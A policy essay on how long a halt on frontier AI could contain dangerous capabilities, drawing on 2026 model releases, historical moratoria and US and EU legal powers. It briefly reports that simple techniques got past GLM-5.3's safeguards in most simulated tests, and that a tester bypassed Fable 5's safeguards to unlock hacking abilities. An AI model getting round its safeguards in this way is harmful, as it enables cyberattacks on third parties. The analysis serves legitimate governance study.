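In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. Epoch AI judged the model a major advance in developing exploits, which are working methods of attacking software flaws. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI test in which models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the test.

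| Release in 2026 | Model | Weights | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Private | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Private | Completed 2 of 10 attempts |
| June | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Public | Reached step 11 on average |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Public release planned for 27 July | Completed 1 of 10 attempts; reached step 17 on average |

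OpenAI matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, made that same month, so it must already have been heading for the same capability. Ordering only Anthropic to halt would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

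Chinese companies took longer to catch up than some commentators thought. On 26 June, Uren (2026) argued in a cybersecurity newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. Three weeks later, after the release of Kimi K3, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

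Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months after Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, in the company's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat the leading US models at finding known flaws and came third at exploiting them. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access, but by mid-September CAISI was assessing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

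They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted this spread when it restricted its own model. Independent results are broadly consistent with their view. Barry's lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with Mythos Preview or slightly below it, depending on whether one counts back from October or August. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

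Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Kimi completed the attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the network had no defenders. The result still means that anyone could download a model with this level of hacking ability about five months after Anthropic released the first one.

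By then, two newer OpenAI models had completed a harder test that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Mythos Preview had also improved soon after its announcement, and a later version tested by AISI completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Followers seldom catch the current leader, but a government that wants to contain a particular capability has to worry about when followers reach it, however far the leader has advanced.

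An order to every leading US developer in April 2026 would thus have kept this kind of hacking ability out of general circulation for roughly five to seven months. The order would have needed to cover post-training as well as large new training runs, at least if other governments had copied it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

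### When a small cluster is enough

These lags apply to companies with large budgets. Developers with smaller budgets, and any restricted by a compute ceiling, have to wait until they can train the capability with the money or compute they have. How long they wait depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a given capability requires.

Researchers estimate how fast training efficiency improves by comparing the training compute of models that reached the same level of ability at different dates. More elaborate versions fit a curve to many models at once. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on Epoch's capabilities index. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 133. The compute needed for a model at least as good as GPT-4 therefore fell by a factor of 6.4 in 21 months, or a factor of about 2.8 per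 year.

Comparing a different pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores within the margin of error of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is less than six months older, and may have used only an eleventh of the compute. That would imply that efficiency improves more than a hundredfold a year. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and some of the difference must come from how the two companies use their compute. Distillation also distorts the comparison, because a model trained on a leader's answers looks efficient when the compute used to find those answers is counted as the leader's. Such problems may be one reason Barnett's range, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, is so wide. The GPT-4 comparison supports a rate near the bottom of that range, but it ends in 2024 and may be out of date.

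Suppose that a capability first takes C₀ FLOP, that a ceiling permits C, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The capability comes under the ceiling after

ln(C₀ / C) / ln(r) years.

If a capability took 10²⁶ FLOP to develop and the ceiling is 10²⁴, the compute needed to reproduce it has to fall by a factor of 100 before it fits under the ceiling. If that requirement falls threefold a year, this takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. At tenfold a year it takes two years, and at sixtyfold a little over 13 months. Nobody can predict within a factor of three how long such a ceiling would hold, which is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on it.

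The rate could also fall during the halt if researchers could no longer run large experiments, or rise if existing AI systems did more of the research. The formula applies only to training. Once someone publishes a model's weights, running the model becomes cheap much sooner than training it does. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier.

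### Followers need chips and a leader

The lags in these estimates all come from periods when the leaders kept advancing. Supporters of a halt can reasonably object that followers would also slow down if the leaders stopped.

The argument that a breakthrough would spread slowly rests partly on chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Experience also matters. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) discusses how such a small model could match the leading US ones, and its simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at this work, having developed the same line of models since 2021. A newcomer with the same chips could not expect to catch up in six months. Followers also learn from the leaders, through distillation and by seeing which ideas succeed,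 and they would lose that help if the leaders stopped.

All this makes a halt more useful than the raw lag suggests, but mainly for preventing the next breakthrough. By the time a government orders a halt, rivals already know that the last breakthrough is possible, and they can keep distilling existing models if the order leaves those on sale. Chip shortages also constrain rivals less than national totals suggest, because a company needs only a small part of its country's supply to train one model. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than GPT-4 had taken three years earlier. OpenAI's near-simultaneous success with GPT-5.5 also suggests that a well-equipped developer does not need a leader to follow.

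No leading developer has ever stopped, so how much its followers would slow down if one did is a matter of judgement. Six months seems like a fair estimate of how long an order for all the leading US companies to halt would contain a capability that needs only some clever post-training, and a low estimate for one that is hard to reproduce.

### When there is still time to act

While only its developer knows about a breakthrough model, the time available to impose a halt depends on how close the nearest rival is. Mythos Preview's nearest rival was weeks behind. A government would therefore have to impose the halt on every leading developer at once, including companies that have not made the advance and may not believe anyone has.

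Once rivals know the capability is possible, a government that can enforce a halt on its own leading companies has perhaps four to eight months before a foreign or open-weight model has the same capability. That is long enough to repair important software and restrict the most dangerous uses, but very short for negotiating an agreement with rivals. Without an agreement, the halt delays the spread but does not prevent it.

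Once a method is known, how quickly others can use it depends on how much compute they have. A company with a large cluster may need only as long as it takes to train a model, and if the method works in post-training, it can start from a model it already has. A limit on large clusters could still keep the capability from everyone with little compute for one to four years, provided that somebody enforces the limit on the companies that own the clusters.

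Once a model's weights are public, it is too late for a halt to contain the capabilities it already has, though a halt could still hold back its successors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, as Martin reports. If that is right, an order given in December 2026 to keep the hacking skills of the newest US models out of general circulation would work for about a year at most, unless it also bound the Chinese developers.

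## Have other fields stopped after a breakthrough?

In a note to its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as dangerous technologies that society had already paused.

Eugenics is not an example of a field that stopped after a breakthrough. It was a set of policies, including compulsory sterilisation, and no breakthrough prompted it. Governments also gave it up slowly. Sweden and some American states were still sterilising people under such laws in the 1970s.

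Human cloning is a better example. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. But hardly anyone wanted one, and the cases that bear on frontier AI are those in which capable people wanted to carry on. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan could foresee no compelling reason to clone a human being and thought that the main purpose of a ban might be to stop "an egocentric billionaire".

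### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco showed that they could join DNA from different sources and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. The bacterium they used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. The halt that followed applied to a known technique that other laboratories could use.

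In July 1974, eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974). It asked researchers worldwide to put off two types of experiment until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

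Everyone observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and Cook-Deegan knew of no violation. Nobody inspected laboratories, but scientists had little to gain from a secret experiment. They earned credit by publishing their results and letting others confirm them, as Fredrickson (1991), who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975, explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The library's history adds that the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its money.

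The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended after seven months, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats to working behind airlocks. Researchers would also use bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The scientists had therefore given up particular experiments for less than a year, and they could do other work in the meantime.

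The NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies that took no NIH money followed them voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the subject within a few years, and although none became law, they gave researchers reason to fear that a scandal would bring stricter regulation. The dangers proved much smaller than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed many of the rules.

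Restraint became harder as the rewards grew. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, won a stage of the race to clone the insulin gene by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. By the time he confirmed his success in March, he knew the carrier was uncertified. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, and in May his superiors announced the result without mentioning the breach. A reporter for *Science* revealed it in September. The NIH and the university investigated and took no further action, but Cook-Deegan reports that a patent lawsuit later revealed facts that both had missed.

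The NIH could punish violations of its rules when it chose to. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy, in violation of American rules. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to show the investigators' report to anyone reviewing his relevant proposals. Such penalties hurt a scientist who depends on grants and on colleagues' good opinion, but a company with its own investors has less to fear from them. Cook-Deegan doubted that even academics would restrain themselves indefinitely. He thought scientists would "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but might not accept a permanent speed limit.

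### Bird flu and the funding pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on any research that would make the virus more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that they extended the pause and that it lasted a year.

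The pause covered experiments but did not stop the method from spreading. An advisory board first recommended that journals leave out some details, then changed its mind, and the details were in print by June 2012 (Scientific American, *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*). The researchers also decided for themselves when to resume. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that enough safety reviews had taken place, although countries had reached different conclusions, with Canada requiring laboratories of the highest safety level and a Dutch commission accepting a lower one. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both teams, agreed that the work should restart, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

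The US government imposed the next halt after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 samples. On 17 October 2014 it stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air, often called gain-of-function research. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Officials could find the affected projects fairly easily because they had the grant files. According to a question-and-answer document from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH first identified 18 projects and then settled the details with each researcher. Discover magazine reported that 21 studies lost funding.

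This pause lasted three years. It ended for NIH grants in December 2017, when HHS set up a review process for such research. The pause applied only to people who wanted federal money. The government encouraged everyone else to stop voluntarily, as BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported, but had no ready way to check whether they did.

Even among government-funded projects, it was unclear which ones the pause covered. The NIH decided that it did not cover a grant for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics still disputed that decision years later. Epstein traces part of the argument to two meanings of "gain of function". HHS examined only four projects in seven years under the review process that replaced the pause. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might produce the kind of pathogen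 the process covered. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the research.

When a government stops funding research, the work can continue privately and become harder to influence. From 1980, the US federal government funded almost no research on human in vitro fertilisation (IVF), but private clinics continued the work. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that by withdrawing funding, the government had lost its most direct way of influencing the field. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could no longer even monitor the research.

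### Edited babies

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that a child's descendants may inherit the change. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of editing genes. *Trust in Science* describes scientists responding much as they had in the 1970s, with informal discussions, a published call for a ban on certain uses and then a larger conference, held in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

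National rules on germline alteration varied. Germany had made it a crime, Britain refused licences for it, and China had guidelines against it but no specific criminal law. No funder had the influence over the world's fertility clinics that the NIH had over molecular biologists in 1974.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had warned the public. The work became public because a journalist came across records of the trial and because He wanted recognition. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later added a specific offence for such work to its criminal code.

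The response may have deterred imitators, since no other group announced the birth of a gene-edited baby in the next few years. A norm against editing babies can survive one offender, because the breach affects a few children and does not give other people the means to repeat it. A halt in AI might fail if even one developer published the weights of a forbidden model, because other people could then run and modify it.

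### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In 1939, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany, according to Time's *Doomsday*. A group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway, and others soon did too.

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had hydrogen bombs, and radioactive fallout had turned much of the public against testing. The three countries stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. Each made its own public promise to stop, and with no inspectors, each side relied on its own instruments to check the other. Explosions in the atmosphere left debris that aircraft could collect, and large underground ones showed up on seismographs, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. During the moratorium, American weapons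 scientists secretly carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which they considered permissible.

The promises weakened before anyone broke them. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but said it would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. Within about two months it had exploded dozens of weapons, including the largest ever tested. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started during the moratorium.

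Arms-control specialists call this a breakout, in which one party resumes the forbidden activity and tries to get ahead of those still complying. The other governments knew about the Soviet tests immediately, but they could only protest and test again themselves. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, and they kept to it much better. It banned the tests that outsiders could most easily detect and let each government keep developing weapons through underground tests.

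### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, prohibits its members, now 188 states, from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no provisions for verification. Imperiale and Casadevall attribute this partly to the difficulty of identifying biological weapons programmes, which need much less distinctive facilities than nuclear weapons programmes do.

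The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its records, but it expanded its weapons programme at about the time the treaty came into force. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave no one a right to inspect. A state could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Detailed evidence came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

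Imperiale and Casadevall still regard the convention as a remarkable achievement, because no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent since 1975. The treaty may be part of the reason, but armies also doubted how useful such weapons would be. This record offers only limited reassurance about a halt in AI, because a halt would aim to prevent development, and the Soviet Union broke the convention's ban on development for more than a decade.

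### What went with compliance

| Case | Who had to stop | Visibility | Who could cut it off | Military or commercial value | Substitute | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small, close-knit field | Fairly high, through publication | NIH, for most US work | Commercial value just emerging | Other experiments, then weakened bacteria | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
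| H5N1 research, 2012–13 | 39 signatories | Fairly high, through publication | Funders, including the NIH | Mainly public health, with possible misuse | Other flu research | Apparently |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | About 20 projects | High to the funder, low elsewhere | US government | Mainly public health, with possible misuse | Safer experiments; private money | Yes, for federal grants |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | Few capable laboratories | Low before a birth | No single body | Very little | IVF and adoption | Apparently |
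| Germline editing, since 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Low before a birth | No single body | Some commercial value | Embryo screening, for most couples | Until 2018 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three states | High, except for small underground tests | Nobody | Very high military value | Existing weapons and laboratory work | Almost three years |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Most states | Low | Nobody | Disputed military value | Other weapons | Not in the Soviet Union |

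Restraint lasted best when only a few people had to stop, and when they had little to gain from working in secret and depended on someone who could take away their money or reputation. It also helped if they had a nearly as useful alternative. Legal force seems to have mattered less. Scientists followed the 1974 appeal although it wasn't legally binding, while the Soviet Union broke a binding treaty. But this comparison is biased against treaties, because governments tend to write them for problems that goodwill cannot solve.

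Seven cases can't establish much more than this. They are not independent, since later scientists had Asilomar as a model, and histories of moratoria leave out the many proposals that nobody adopted. They also leave out breaches that stayed secret. A reporter exposed Ullrich, and a defector exposed Biopreparat. In 1985, before that defection, a historian could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a probable success. The lack of known breaches of the 1974 moratorium is more believable, because a biologist had little to gain from a result that had to stay secret.

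Frontier AI shares some of the helpful features. Only a few companies would have to stop, and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers, which might play a role like the NIH's. But scientists have to reapply when a grant runs out, whereas chips keep working after they are sold. AI companies also have much more to gain from secrecy than academic biologists did, because they can use an unpublished model in their own research or sell access to it. Companies could also fall back on their existing models as a substitute, which would let some of the development continue, as underground testing did.

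The largest difference from 1974 is in what the participants would give up. Paul Berg, who organised the original appeal, warned in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that its success would be hard to repeat. He was thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, where economic interests and moral conflicts were already entrenched. The economic part of his warning applies even more strongly to frontier AI, which also has military value.

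The nuclear test moratorium is the closest match in those respects, because a few rivals gave up something valuable with no authority above them. It lasted almost three years, several times the four to eight months by which followers now trail the leading AI models. But aircraft could detect a rival's nuclear test by collecting fallout, which a training run doesn't produce. A government that relied on this precedent should also expect the other side to spend the halt preparing to resume.

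## Who has the legal power to order a halt?

AI companies answer to at least their home governments, whereas the governments that stopped nuclear tests in 1958 had no authority above them. In June 2026 the United States forced one AI company to withdraw its best models. That order is the closest thing so far to a test of a compulsory halt.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for government bodies and selected partners. On 12 June the company received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. BIS had previously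 used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

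The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

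Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, offered an explanation, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that unlocked its hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported. The head of BIS later told Congress that the decision rested on a risk evaluation, but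 S&P Global reported that he placed responsibility for such assessments elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and allowed access for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) described as a Commerce review, and the models returned the next day. A week before, an Anthropic customer had sued to overturn the order, but the department itself ended it after negotiating with Anthropic.

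### What the order did not stop

The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a private model within hours. The government needed only one letter to impose the rule, and anyone with an account could have detected a breach. But the order only controlled access, so Anthropic remained free to train a successor, and its American staff could lawfully keep using both models for research. The ban on foreign staff may have slowed some of that work, and Rozenshtein points out that it could have kept out the people needed to fix the fault. A government could exploit this dependence on foreign researchers to hamper development, though it would be a clumsy way to stop a training run.

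The order applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking skills, stayed on sale, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models. The order could therefore do little to contain the capability.

The order also depended on Anthropic holding the weights. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The government also loses much of its legal power over them, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

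### Whether it was lawful

The legal dispute is whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. BIS has traditionally understood a release as the transfer of something like source code. A user of Fable 5 never sees its code or weights, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests that many members thought the government lacked this power.

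Commerce could reply that access allows distillation, which would give a foreign laboratory part of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but that argument supports blocking dangerous answers more than it supports withdrawing a whole model.

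The order was also much broader than the regulation it was based on, which concerns military intelligence in particular countries. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technologies.

Anthropic complied with the letter even though its legal basis looks weak. A company that defies such a letter risks prosecution, and a lawsuit may take longer than the order lasts. A doubtful power may therefore be enough to impose a halt of a few weeks. For a halt of a year or more, the government would need a power that could survive in court.

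### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, a much milder measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

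Critics at first thought this was too weak. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the president had created the framework for a workable system but had failed to make it mandatory. A commentary in Just Security replied, in effect, that he could not have done so alone. It said compulsory licensing would need the authority of an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block it otherwise.

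By the end of the month the scheme looked less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Altman said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August officials reportedly completed the framework for voluntary reviews and declined to publish it.

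Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company can refuse, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner's October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), added that the unpublished framework left it unclear which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. Some on the right had reached the same view by June, when the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

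Conner's description matches how the leading American companies now release their models. It would be less accurate if one of them went to court, because the threat depends on the same contested reading of export law. The executive order also sets no conditions on training.

### Other powers, and what they reach

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US law for economic emergencies, lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to limit some cloud services to Russia. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in its own data centre, because there may be no foreign party involved. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials", and the customer who sued over the June order argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify.

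The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to giving a president power over training. Congress passed it to get goods made for national defence, so its main powers let a president put government contracts first and allocate materials and facilities. A president might try to allocate computing capacity away from frontier training, but that would be a novel use of a law about increasing production. The act also allows the government to demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but his order did not restrict the training itself. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

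The European Commission has clearer powers, though they begin later in a model's life. Under the EU's AI Act, it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. Article 93 also allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is formally a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer planning to sell in Europe has to assess risks that arise during development, but the Commission has no general power to forbid a training run. A company that stayed out of the European market could also ignore a recall.

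American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models before deploying them and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives it some information about unreleased models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for such companies, and no official can use the law to block a model. Laws in New York and Illinois also focus on transparency.

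An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have required developers to build in the means for a full shutdown before they began training a covered model, and banned them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

| Power | Training | Release | Use of an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as Commerce applied them in June | Only indirectly, through foreign staff | Yes, on a disputed legal basis | Yes, for foreign nationals and in practice for everyone |
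| Executive Order 14409 | No | Voluntary review and delay | No |
| US emergency economic powers | Poor fit for domestic training | Doubtful, because of the exemption for information | Possibly, for foreign customers |
| Defense Production Act | Reporting; allocation of computing is untested | No clear power to block | No clear power to stop it |
| EU AI Act | No general power to forbid it | Yes, within the EU | Withdrawal or recall within the EU |
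| California's SB 53 | No | Disclosure only | Incident and risk reports |

None of these laws clearly allows a government to order an American company to stop training a frontier model. Companies can't easily agree among themselves to stop, because antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. A president who wanted to stop training immediately would have to stretch the meaning of an old statute, or rely on companies' reluctance to fight a government that buys their products and controls their exports.

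### What Congress might add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a formal system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, days before the Commerce letter arrived. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing by a government agency or an authorised private body. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

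This would replace the improvised June letter with stated criteria and outside evidence. But a test before release comes too late to stop a company from using a model internally for automated research. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may become necessary if AI starts to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. In November he called for the government to have the power to block risky training, as part of a wider plan for pacing AI development.

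In September, Senate negotiators were working on something similar. They wanted to require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Under their proposal, the government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the main fight as one over who would run the safety tests. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

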